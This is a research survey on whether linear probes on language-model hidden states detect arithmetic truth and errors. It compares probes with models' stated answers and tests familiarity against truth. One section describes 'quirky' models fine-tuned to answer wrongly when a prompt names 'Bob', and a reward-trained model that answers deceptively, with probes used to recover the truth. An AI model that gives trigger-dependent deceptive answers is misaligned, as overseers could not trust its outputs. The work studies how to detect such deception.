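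Hints in the prompt can also change a model's stated answers. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) studied whether models recognize math problems made unsolvable by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would say it was. Strongly hinting that the problem might be unsolvable changed only the second probe's prediction in 27% to 55% of cases, and only the first probe's in 8% to 13%. It also led the models to reject more of the unsolvable problems, without wrongly rejecting many solvable ones.

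So the hint mostly changed what the models said, and asking without it would have understated what they could recognize. However, the solvability probe had an AUROC of only 0.655 to 0.872, so it is an imperfect measure of what the models knew, and its relative stability doesn't prove that their knowledge was stable.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a formal definition of hidden knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute K, the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. For "What is 37 + 15?", the pairs could be 52 and 51, 52 and 55, and so on. A model has hidden knowledge if

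K(probe) > K(best score from the output probabilities) + Δ

where both values are averages over all questions and Δ is a margin large enough to exclude chance. Because K compares answers to the same question, a general tendency to say yes cancels out.

They applied this to about 1,700 factual questions and three ways of scoring answers from the output: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The probes' K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for a Llama model to 57% higher for a Gemma model. A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap. But only the probes had learned from labelled answers, so they still had an advantage in the comparison.

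A fair test should evaluate the probe and the model's stated answers on the same items with the same labels. It should also fit a threshold to the model's output probabilities and try several prompts, since a single bad prompt can completely hide an ability. Finally, it should include answers given after written reasoning, to show whether the probe is needed to get the right answer. A correct answer after reasoning doesn't show that the information was there when the model first read the statement, because reasoning lets the model do additional computation.

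| Condition | Yuchi and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark | Villuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same labels for both methods | Yes, with fine-tuning | No, only a few examples in the prompt | No, only one fitted threshold |
| Fitted threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several prompts | Different examples, same wording | Different examples | Yes |
| Written reasoning | No | No | Yes, for the smallest model |

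Marks and Tegmark tried to improve the LLaMA-2 models' answers by varying the number of solved examples in the prompt and testing several sets of them. They also set a threshold on P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) so that the model labelled half the statements true, which improved accuracy by a few percentage points. They still describe this calibrated prompting as a surprisingly weak baseline. Their datasets include number comparisons written in words, so this is some of the better evidence that a probe can beat a well-prompted model on simple mathematical statements. The result doesn't show whether the advantage would remain after fine-tuning.

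In a later replication with roughly 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, however, many probes were less accurate than simply prompting the model to be calibrated. The replication used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which are very different from numerical comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The better method may well depend on the kind of statement.

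*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) provides a check on the role of labels. It compared probes with stated answers on three sets of factual questions. On one set, GPT2-XL's stated answers were 51.1% correct and its probe was 63.5% correct. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct answers, its stated answers beat the probe by 4.0 points on that set and by 6.9 on another, but trailed it by 1.7 on the third. The cross-notation comparisons show much the same pattern. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's own often gave better accuracy than the probe alone, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed.

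### The missing comparison for equations

No one seems to have compared probes with models' stated answers on plain equations like "37 + 15 = 52." The closest 2026 evidence is in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, where Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. Some planted results were off by one and others were ten times too large. In all five setups, a probe distinguished problems with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and it reached at least 0.91 on types of error absent from its training data. The best of six measures based on the output probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69.

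The difference is impressive, but the six measures are weak baselines. They measure the model's uncertainty about its wording, such as how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model can continue confidently from a wrong number without any of them changing. Goel and colleagues also asked the models for a confidence score, but the scores were almost all very high or very low, and error rates were about the same in both groups. The obvious baseline would be the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether the earlier result is correct, with a threshold fitted on the probe's training labels.

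The probe also performed at about chance level (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53) in predicting whether a planted error would make the model's final answer wrong. Someone monitoring the model could use the probe to detect a mistake in the text, but not to predict whether the model would recover from it.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on written solutions, gives an example in which a probe distinguishes a wrong solution from a correct one but the model's confidence ratings do not. In the wrong solution, Qwen2.5-3B used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week and got 7,800 instead of 1,820. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5 for both solutions. A probe trained to detect wrong solutions gave the wrong one a score of 0.932 and the correct one 0.004. No threshold on the ratings can separate these two solutions, but the probabilities the model assigned to each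 possible rating might. The two solutions were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such cases are.

For equations, the missing comparison with the model's own answers would take very little extra work. The prompts in which Poulis and colleagues ask whether an equation is correct already end in "Answer:", so the same run that produces the hidden state also produces the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Fitting a threshold to these probabilities on the 700 training equations and testing it on the other 300 would show how much of the probe's accuracy could be obtained from the output alone.

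## Do hidden states hold the right result when the model gives a wrong one?

When a small model gets a sum wrong, probes can often still read the right result from its hidden states. But a hidden state can contain a result that has no effect on what the model writes, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. That conclusion combines three different claims, which the table separates for a model that accepts the false equation "37 + 15 = 55."

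| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The right result is present | A hidden state contains 52 | A probe reads 52, and controls suggest that the probe isn't doing the addition |
| The model compares it with the written result | A hidden state reflects the mismatch between 52 and 55 | A linear probe separates true equations from false ones made of the same numbers |
| The model uses it | The 52, or the mismatch, affects what the model writes | Changing that part of the hidden state changes the answer |

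### Two digits in one hidden state

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested the first claim on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They had it add nearly every pair of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000, and it got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or 1.04%. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. About 66% had the wrong tens digit and 16% the wrong ones digit. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time from the left, so it must produce the hundreds digit before the digits that might carry into it.

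The researchers trained one probe to predict the hundreds digit that Gemma was about to write and another to predict the correct one. Both read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The researchers used 800 sums, 560 for training and 240 for testing. Gemma answered about half of the 800 incorrectly.

Without the even split, a probe that read only Gemma's output would seem to find the correct digit almost perfectly, because Gemma's digit is correct on about 99% of ordinary sums. On the balanced set, such a probe would find the correct digit only half the time. In the last few of Gemma's 26 layers, the best probes were about 92% accurate for the output digit and over 90% accurate for the correct one. To reach 90% overall, even a probe that was right on every sum Gemma got right would need to be right on 80% of the sums Gemma got wrong.

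### The circular probe

Sun and colleagues designed one of their probes after plotting the hidden states. At layer 15 the digits were mixed together, but at layer 25 they formed groups arranged roughly in a circle. The circular probe has two weight vectors:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), predicted digit = 10θ / 2π

The two products are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and atan2 gives its angle around the origin, from 0 to 2π. A full turn covers the ten digits, so each digit takes up 36 degrees, and 9 is next to 0.

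The plain linear probe in the same study computes a single number, w·h + b, and rounds it to the nearest digit. It did badly at every layer. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, so that digit *d* is at the point (cos 36*d*°, sin 36*d*°). The weighted sum that fits the digits best is then 4.5 − cos 36*d*° − 3.08 sin 36*d*°, which gives these outputs:

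| Correct digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the plain linear probe | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

Eight of the outputs round to a wrong digit, and those for 4 and 5 fall exactly halfway between two digits. A single weighted sum can't rise steadily all the way around a circle, because it must return to its starting value.

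A logistic probe avoids this by giving each digit its own weight vector and choosing the digit with the highest score. If each vector points at its digit's place on the circle, the probe identifies all ten digits correctly. In Gemma, the logistic probe did about as well as the circular probe. The circular probe's success with only two weight vectors suggests that a circle describes the digits' arrangement well, but not that Gemma calculates with angles.

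### Turning the probes into an error detector

If the two probes disagree about the digit, the answer is probably wrong. Sun and colleagues used this to build detectors from circular probes, logistic probes and small neural networks, and trained a single network to predict directly whether Gemma's digit was correct. All of them were close to chance in early layers, but most were over 90% accurate in later layers, and the best reached about 95%. Results were similar for the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3, for subtraction and for numbers of up to five digits.

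A detector this accurate would still raise many false alarms on ordinary sums, because Gemma makes so few errors. Gemma would get about 104 out of 10,000 sums wrong. A detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers would flag 99 wrong answers and 495 right ones. Since Gemma is right 99% of the time, replacing all of its digits with the truth probe's would make sense only if the probe is much more accurate on ordinary sums than on the balanced set.

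The model makes more errors on word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones. They then had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on a roughly balanced set of these steps, almost as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves.

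When Gemma wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%. The best probe for the output digit was still 87% accurate, but the best probe for the correct digit was only 69% accurate. The correct digit seems to be stored less reliably than the one Gemma is about to write, or at least in a form that changes more with the surrounding text.

Sun and colleagues then tried to correct the errors their detector found. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a short message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the equation. This corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. A message worded as an admission of error and a promise to work through the sum step by step led to only 11 corrections.

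That is a modest gain, and the study doesn't compare it with prompting Gemma to redo randomly chosen steps. The low rate doesn't show that the stored digit is useless. The message to Gemma flags an error but leaves out the digit that the truth probe read, so Gemma may just repeat the failed calculation.

These experiments support the claim that Gemma's hidden states hold the right result, though perhaps only in part, since the probes may be completing a calculation that Gemma has not finished. They cannot show that Gemma compares the right result with its written answer, because at the equals sign it has not written an answer yet. The detector makes that comparison outside the model.

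### How can the right and wrong digits coexist?

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation based on harder sums. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined hidden states at the last of its 36 layers. From a single state, simple probes could read the correct digit, the digit the model was about to write, the sum of the current column and the carry into that column.

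In their account, the model usually adds the column correctly but only estimates the carry, as a continuous quantity called the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds to 5, so with the carry the correct digit is 6, and the full sum is 651.

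The model's estimate is Φ plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of, say, 0.05. If Φ is 1.51, the estimate will almost never cross a whole number, and the digit will be right. But if Φ is 1.97, the estimate will exceed 2 about 27% of the time, and the model will write a digit that is one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster near these thresholds. The hidden states for these errors also tended to lie between the groups for neighboring digits.

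On this account, a probe could find the right result in a hidden state that holds only a correct column sum and a carry that is uncertain between two values. The probe then has to choose between two neighboring digits, and training on correct answers may let it choose slightly better than the model does. Gemma's errors fit this account in one respect, since it made the fewest errors on the ones digit, which needs no carry.

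Wen and colleagues also used the idea to correct errors while the model was writing. They read the column sum and the carry potential separately, checked whether they agreed with the model's digit, and recovered some of the lost accuracy. This shows that the hidden states contain enough information for an outside procedure to correct some answers that the model itself gets wrong.

### A check that happens too early

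In the experiments above, the model wrote the wrong result itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead put an error into the text and examined why models overlook it. They built each short word problem and its worked solution from one of eight templates, then added a phrase such as "The above reasoning is", which the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". Each solution stated the result in an equation and again in a closing sentence, such as one about how many apples Jane has. Each problem involved adding two one-digit numbers whose sum had two digits.

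The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct one. A model got credit for a pair only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct one.

| Model | "5 + 8 = 16", then 13 apples | "5 + 8 = 13", then 16 apples | "5 + 8 = 16", then 16 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
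| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and a model that labeled every solution valid would get none. Three of the four models fell below 25% when the same error appeared in both places. The mathematics-trained model was nearly perfect at the first two tasks but did worst at the third. So its 99% accuracy comes mostly from detecting that two written numbers differ, rather than from checking the addition.

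The models could do the sums. When the prompt stopped at the equals sign, all four gave the right result every time.

To find out what the models were doing instead, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the choice between "valid" and "invalid". Their method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing the signal along one connection with the signal from the other prompt in the pair. For each template, a circuit of 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, was enough to reproduce the full model's preference between the two words almost exactly.

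Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the number in the closing sentence. Some of the attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, attended strongly from the digits of that number to the digits of the equation's result when the two matched. If both numbers are 16, the heads detect a match and the solution passes the model's check.

They tested this on solutions with the same error in both places. In six heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they replaced the attention pattern with one from a solution whose two numbers differed. The model then caught many more of the errors, and similar interventions worked in the other three models. The test shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it exaggerates their normal effect because the researchers also multiplied the inserted patterns by a factor of more than three.

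Bertolazzi and colleagues used linear probes to find when the right result became available. They trained a probe at each layer and at several tokens on 4,000 hidden states, 500 from each template, and tested it on another 800. The hidden states all came from solutions with the same error in both places, so the correct sum did not appear in the text. The probes were nearly perfect in the upper layers of all four models. Phi-3-Mini had the clearest signal in the middle layers and also caught more of the repeated errors than the other models did. This would make sense if a result available in earlier layers is easier to check against, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

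The probe results are weak evidence by themselves. Only 45 ordered pairs of single digits have a two-digit sum, so the same pairs must appear in both training and testing. Accuracy might also rise late just because that is when information about both numbers reaches the token, with the probe doing the addition.

The better evidence comes from an intervention that moved the result to an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers took the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Every result in these problems starts with 1, so in "5 + 8 = 16" the hidden state taken from the 1 should contain the model's prediction for the next digit, 3. Adding it at the 6 makes this prediction available early enough for the remaining layers to compare it with the written digit.

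Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The model could not have done this by rejecting every solution, because it also had to accept the correct one in each pair. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the equation did not fall much. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini also improved greatly, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the simplicity of their method. A useful control would be to add the late hidden state from a different sum. If the improvement depends on the content of the state, this should not help the model catch the error.

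So these models hold the right result and use it to complete an equation, but their usual check compares the two written numbers with each other. When the researchers supply the right result earlier, the models can also use it to judge the solution. Larger models must make some comparison between a computed result and a written one, however, because probes find a signal for the truth of one-operation equations in their later layers.

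### Models trained to give wrong answers

In an older line of research, researchers induced the errors deliberately. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets, including addition, to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". For example, if the rule were to add ten to every sum, the model would accept "37 + 15 = 62" when the prompt named Bob and reject it when the prompt named Alice.

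The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's to see whether the probes' outputs would match the correct answer or the model's wrong one. The outputs usually matched the correct answer in the middle layers, but sometimes matched the model's answer in later layers.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which show the model the same question with each of two opposite answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 1.0 in truthful contexts and 0.2 in untruthful ones, recovering 89% of the gap would raise it to about 0.91. The 89% figure covers all the datasets, not only arithmetic.

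It is less obvious why such a probe should work, because the correct answer and the model's answer are always the same on Alice's prompts, so the training data doesn't determine which of them the probe will track. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is positive for true statements, and the second is positive when the model is about to call the statement true. The table gives the score that a difference-in-means probe trained on Alice's prompts assigns to a true statement that the model rejects because it comes from Bob.

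| Layer | Alice, true | Alice, false | Probe direction | Bob, true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, with truth stronger | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (4, 2) | (2, −1) | 6 |
| Late, with the output stronger | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (2, 4) | (1, −2) | −6 |

As with the number comparisons, the outcome depends on which feature is stronger. The pattern across layers in the quirky models would make sense if the model computed whether the statement was true before it computed its answer.

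A follow-up, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026), examines the same ambiguity in a model trained with rewards, whose answers in deceptive contexts are the exact opposite of the truth. It addresses the ambiguity by fitting the probe on a mixture of contexts so that the output feature cancels out, as the order of the numbers does when a probe is trained on both "larger" and "smaller" statements. It also notes that the probes Mallen and colleagues fitted with correct labels on Bob's prompts recovered the knowledge nearly as well as probes did in truthful contexts. The failure of a probe trained only on truthful contexts is therefore poor evidence that the information has disappeared.

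The quirky models come closest to showing the second claim, that the model has compared the right result with the proposed one. As with equations, a linear probe can succeed on Bob's prompts only if the model has combined the question with the proposed answer. The model does not output that judgment, but it may well use it to produce its answer. The easiest way to add ten to every sum is to find the right sum first. The right result has no similar use in an accidental error such as Gemma's, so the success of probes on quirky models does not show how often the right result survives an ordinary mistake.

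### Present but unused?

*Attention Deficits in Language Models (2026)* reports a case outside arithmetic in which a model outputs the wrong value while its hidden state still contains the right one, which the paper describes as information that is "present but not used". In a task with about 50 candidate values and competing variables, the model gave the correct value only 25.5% of the time. When it was wrong, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct value with 73.9% accuracy, about 37 times chance.

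A probe gives better evidence that the hidden states hold the correct value than that the model doesn't use it. The value might still make the correct answer more probable without making it the most probable. To test whether the model uses the value, researchers have to change it in the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

Several attempts to change a model's mathematical reasoning by shifting its hidden states have failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read the carries and output digits of a calculation, with similar accuracy across layers and only a small drop partway through the written reasoning. But shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions did not change the carries as intended.

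*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found a similar result for whole solutions. Across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, hidden states predicted wrong solutions better than the text did, with an AUROC 0.20 higher. A probe could predict a wrong solution from the first reasoning step with an AUROC of 0.79, before any error had appeared in the text, though at that stage it may be detecting that the problem is hard. Four interventions failed to use the signal to correct errors, and the paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

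That conclusion may be too strong. One of the four interventions inserted hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to 0%. Because this intervention destroyed the text, it can't show whether the model uses a particular piece of information in those states. A narrower intervention might succeed. In the work on comparing two-digit numbers, replacing a single direction worked far better than replacing the whole hidden state.

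Gemma's three-digit sums would be a good test case for an intervention. Researchers could take a sum that Gemma gets wrong, change only the part of the hidden state from which the truth probe reads the correct digit, and see whether Gemma outputs a different digit. If it doesn't, they could make the same change in the part that predicts Gemma's output, to check whether an intervention of this size can affect the answer at all.

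## Do probes follow mathematical truth or the familiarity of the text?

People write "37 + 15 = 52" much more often than "37 + 15 = 55", so a probe could separate true equations from false ones using familiarity alone. Researchers have tried to rule this out for factual statements, but they usually measure plausibility, the probability the model assigns to the text, instead of counting how often the text occurs in the training data. For facts the two are closely linked, because a model assigns a high probability to "Paris is in France" after training on it many times. They can differ for a sum like "347 + 586 = 933", which may be rare in the training data even though the model assigns a high probability to its result.

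### How often do equations occur in training data?

Researchers can count equations directly when a model's training data is public. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched about 2.6 million post-training records and found 76 of 98 two-digit sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of 98 six-digit sums. It did not search the much larger body of general text used earlier, in pretraining, so more of these sums probably appear in the full training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) used a searchable index of Dolma, the public pretraining data of the OLMo models, to estimate how often text like "x + y =" occurs with numbers below 100. The same method could count correct and incorrect equations separately.

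The equations of Poulis and colleagues use numbers from 1 to 99. There are only 9,801 ordered pairs of these numbers, and many of their true sums must occur in training data. There are 970,299 ordered triples, even before choosing the operations, so most two-operation equations, true or false, probably never occur there. A probe that detected familiar text would therefore do well with one operation and badly with two, which is the pattern Poulis and colleagues found. They attribute it to the models' trouble computing and holding intermediate results, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

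Two of their other results count against familiarity. Probes can read the truth of city facts by layer 4 but the truth of one-operation equations only in much later layers, and there is no obvious reason a familiar equation should take longer to recognize than a familiar sentence. Probes also do almost perfectly on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which are unlikely to be common in training data. The second result is weaker evidence, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together even if the whole sentence doesn't. Repeating the one-operation test with four-digit sums would help, as long as the model can do them, because the true and false equations would be equally unfamiliar.

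The familiarity of individual numbers can also affect a probe's accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that GPT-J-6B was more accurate on additions and multiplications whose first number was more common in its training data. *Pythia* (2023), which followed a family of models through training, found that this correlation emerged only in the larger ones. These are old models, and the effect may be weaker in newer ones that add more reliably. But if a model adds common numbers more reliably, a probe will be more accurate on equations with common numbers even if it follows the model's calculation of whether the equation is true rather than familiarity.

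For recalled facts, frequency in the training data also affects how a model stores information. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) approximated the step from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an answer such as "trumpet" with a linear formula. They then used the formula to edit hidden states and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together. The formula worked almost perfectly for kinds of fact whose subject-answer pairs occurred together at least 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's.

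Few three-digit sums can come close to those counts. Yet linear probes recover the correct leading digit of Gemma 2 2B's three-digit sums with over 90% accuracy. They should find very little if models stored sums the same way as facts. This suggests that a model can represent a calculated result linearly without many occurrences of that particular sum, but it doesn't show that the same holds for whether an equation is true.

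### Which probability measures plausibility?

The probability of an equation has two parts:

log P(equation) = log P(left side) + log P(result, given the left side)

The table uses invented but reasonable probabilities to show how differently the two parts can behave.

| Equation | Left side | Result, given the left side | Whole equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 1 in 100,000 |
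| 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 20 million |
| 347 + 586 = 933 | 1 in 1 billion | 97% | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 347 + 586 = 934 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.5% | 1 in 200 billion |

The equation "2 + 2 = 5" is about 50 times as probable as "347 + 586 = 933" as a whole, but 933 is nearly 200 times as probable as 5 when each result is scored given the sum before it. The probability of the whole equation depends heavily on which numbers are added, so across different sums it behaves much like familiarity, whereas the probability of the result depends on whether the model can add. Two researchers could therefore both say they controlled for plausibility when the quantities they controlled for were almost unrelated.

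### The test with likely and unlikely text

Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study is still the best-known attempt to separate truth from plausibility. The table gives their correlations between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log-probabilities. The last column, 1 − r², is the share of the variation in truth that a linear fit on log-probability leaves unexplained.

| Statements | Correlation (r) | Variation in truth left |
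|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | 28% |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 | 10% |
| Cities and countries, with "not" | −0.63 | 60% |
| Spanish words, with "not" | −0.89 | 21% |

Probes for likely versus unlikely text were trained on 10,000 texts generated by LLaMA-13B that made no factual claims. Each text ended in either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where true statements are also the probable ones, but failed where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

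*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives further evidence that truth probes for factual statements detect more than plausibility. It used statements that people of a past era believed, many of which sound plausible but are false. The direction of a probe trained to separate these from statements false for that era was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark don't report the correlation between truth and the model's probabilities for their number comparisons, so this control is missing for the mathematical statements. Using both "larger" and "smaller" statements doesn't replace it, because a model that can compare numbers should give true endings higher probability in both sets, and the correlation should therefore keep the same sign. They also write that their statements separate truth from being likely to appear in training data, but they measured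 the model's probabilities and did not count occurrences in the data.

An arithmetic version of the negated sets would be easy to make. The statement "37 + 15 is not equal to 55" is true, but its ending is improbable because thousands of other numbers would also make it true. A model might well assign the highest probability to 52, which would make the statement false. If a probe trained on ordinary equations and some negated ones gave high scores to new true statements with improbable endings, it could not be relying on the probability of the result.

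### Why not just subtract plausibility?

Researchers sometimes control for an unwanted property by removing its effect statistically. When that property is plausibility, the correction can also remove the truth signal. If truth and plausibility have a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of the variation in truth is left. If a model nearly always gets its sums right, the correlation between truth and the probability the model gives the result could be near 0.99, which would leave about 2%. A probe might then appear to fail because the correction had removed almost all of the truth signal.

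Matching true and false equations by the probability the model assigns to their results has the same problem, because it requires sums that the model gets wrong or answers with low confidence. Gemma 2 2B gets only about 1% of three-digit sums wrong, so matching would discard nearly all the data and keep the most unusual cases.

Controlling for how often each statement appears in the training data is much safer. If neither "347 + 586 = 933" nor "347 + 586 = 934" appears there, both counts are zero and the correction changes nothing. One of the numbers 933 and 934 may still be more common than the other, but a researcher can balance this by using each result equally often in true and false equations.

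### Do probes fail on unusual text?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, provide the main evidence that truth probes depend on familiar text. They rewrote statements and answers from four datasets, mostly keeping the meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels. They trained more than 2,000 probes across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained and tested each probe on the same version of the text, so a drop in performance can't come from a difference between the training and test versions.

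Perplexity measured how unusual each version was. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over all tokens, so less probable text has a higher perplexity. On the original versions of Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, linear probes, small neural networks and the stated answers of Llama 3.1 8B all had AUROCs of at least 0.96. All three did worse as perplexity rose, but the probes declined somewhat less steeply than the stated answers. The standardized slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the network and −0.64 for the stated answers.

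The decline varied a lot between models. On the same statements, the network's slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. The decline was no smaller when Haller and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B normally answers correctly, so an inability to answer the questions doesn't explain it.

Perplexity measures plausibility, but the researchers checked it against familiarity using OLMo's public training data. Across 12 versions of the simple statements, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in the data, so the two measures share about 48% of their variation. The performance of the network probe and the stated answers also declined with familiarity when the researchers used these counts instead of perplexity. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation,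 because translation lowered AUROC without raising perplexity, and topics with more probable text were not consistently more robust.

The choice of layer may exaggerate the decline, because Haller and colleagues picked the best layer on the original text and used it for every altered version. Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction can make the truth signal appear at a later layer, and typos might do the same. If so, a probe at a later layer could still separate true statements from false ones. Typos can also destroy information, since any reader may find a misspelled name hard to identify.

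Even if the whole decline is real, the probes might be reading a truth signal that weakens in unusual text, rather than reading familiarity. A weaker signal would move the scores of true and false statements closer together, whereas a probe that read familiarity would give low scores to true statements in strange wording. AUROC on a single altered version doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

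None of the four datasets is about arithmetic, and some of the changes would not work on equations. For example, a typo that turns 37 into 87 makes a true equation false. Researchers could instead write "thirty-seven plus fifteen equals fifty-two", or put the result first, as in "52 = 37 + 15". If true and false equations were still separable after these changes, it would be hard to attribute the separation to familiar strings of text.

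Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested the role of familiarity by retraining linear probes on 21 models after relabelling invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", as true. If the probes could recognize truth only through familiarity, adding unfamiliar text to the true class should have disrupted them badly. Yet of the true statements the probes had previously recognized, fewer than 2% of those about cities and fewer than 8% of the word definitions lost their "true" label. When the researchers instead put 100 invented statements into the prompt, the typical model stopped endorsing about half of the true city statements it had previously endorsed.

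The probes' low figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe that called every statement true would lose no true statements. Dies and colleagues also had no training data to search, so they estimated familiarity from the models' token probabilities. For sums, this substitute would fail in the most important cases, where the equation is rare but the model gives its result a high probability.

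### How could training create a truth direction?

Language models are trained to predict text, with no labels marking which statements are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose why a truth direction might still form. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model that detects one false statement can predict the next more accurately.

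They tested the idea on artificial texts that each contain two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. In a share ρ of the texts both facts are correct, and in the rest both answers are random. A model that detects whether the first answer is correct knows whether to expect a correct second one. With many possible answers, this reduces its prediction loss by

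H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are correct and 0.08 bits when 99% are. A truth direction still formed at 99%, but only late in training. A one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of text, while a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500.

The model detects a false answer in three steps:

1. From the subject, it predicts the answer it has memorized, such as Paris for the capital of France.
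2. It subtracts the answer in the text. If the text has Paris, the two cancel. If it has Rome, both leave a trace in the hidden state.
3. The model rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, a standard operation called layer normalization. A state with leftover traces has to shrink more, so its other entries become smaller.

For example, suppose that before rescaling, the hidden state has a constant entry of 1 for both true and false statements, and a mismatch adds two more entries, 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. After rescaling to length 1, the constant entry is still 1 for the true statement but 1/√3, about 0.58, for the false one. A linear probe can detect this difference whatever the subject and answer are.

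Ravfogel and colleagues also found that small transformers trained on real facts memorize first and develop a truth direction later. They saw signs of the incentive in Llama 3 8B, where putting two false sentences before a fact, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Shifting the hidden states towards the average for true statements raised that probability again.

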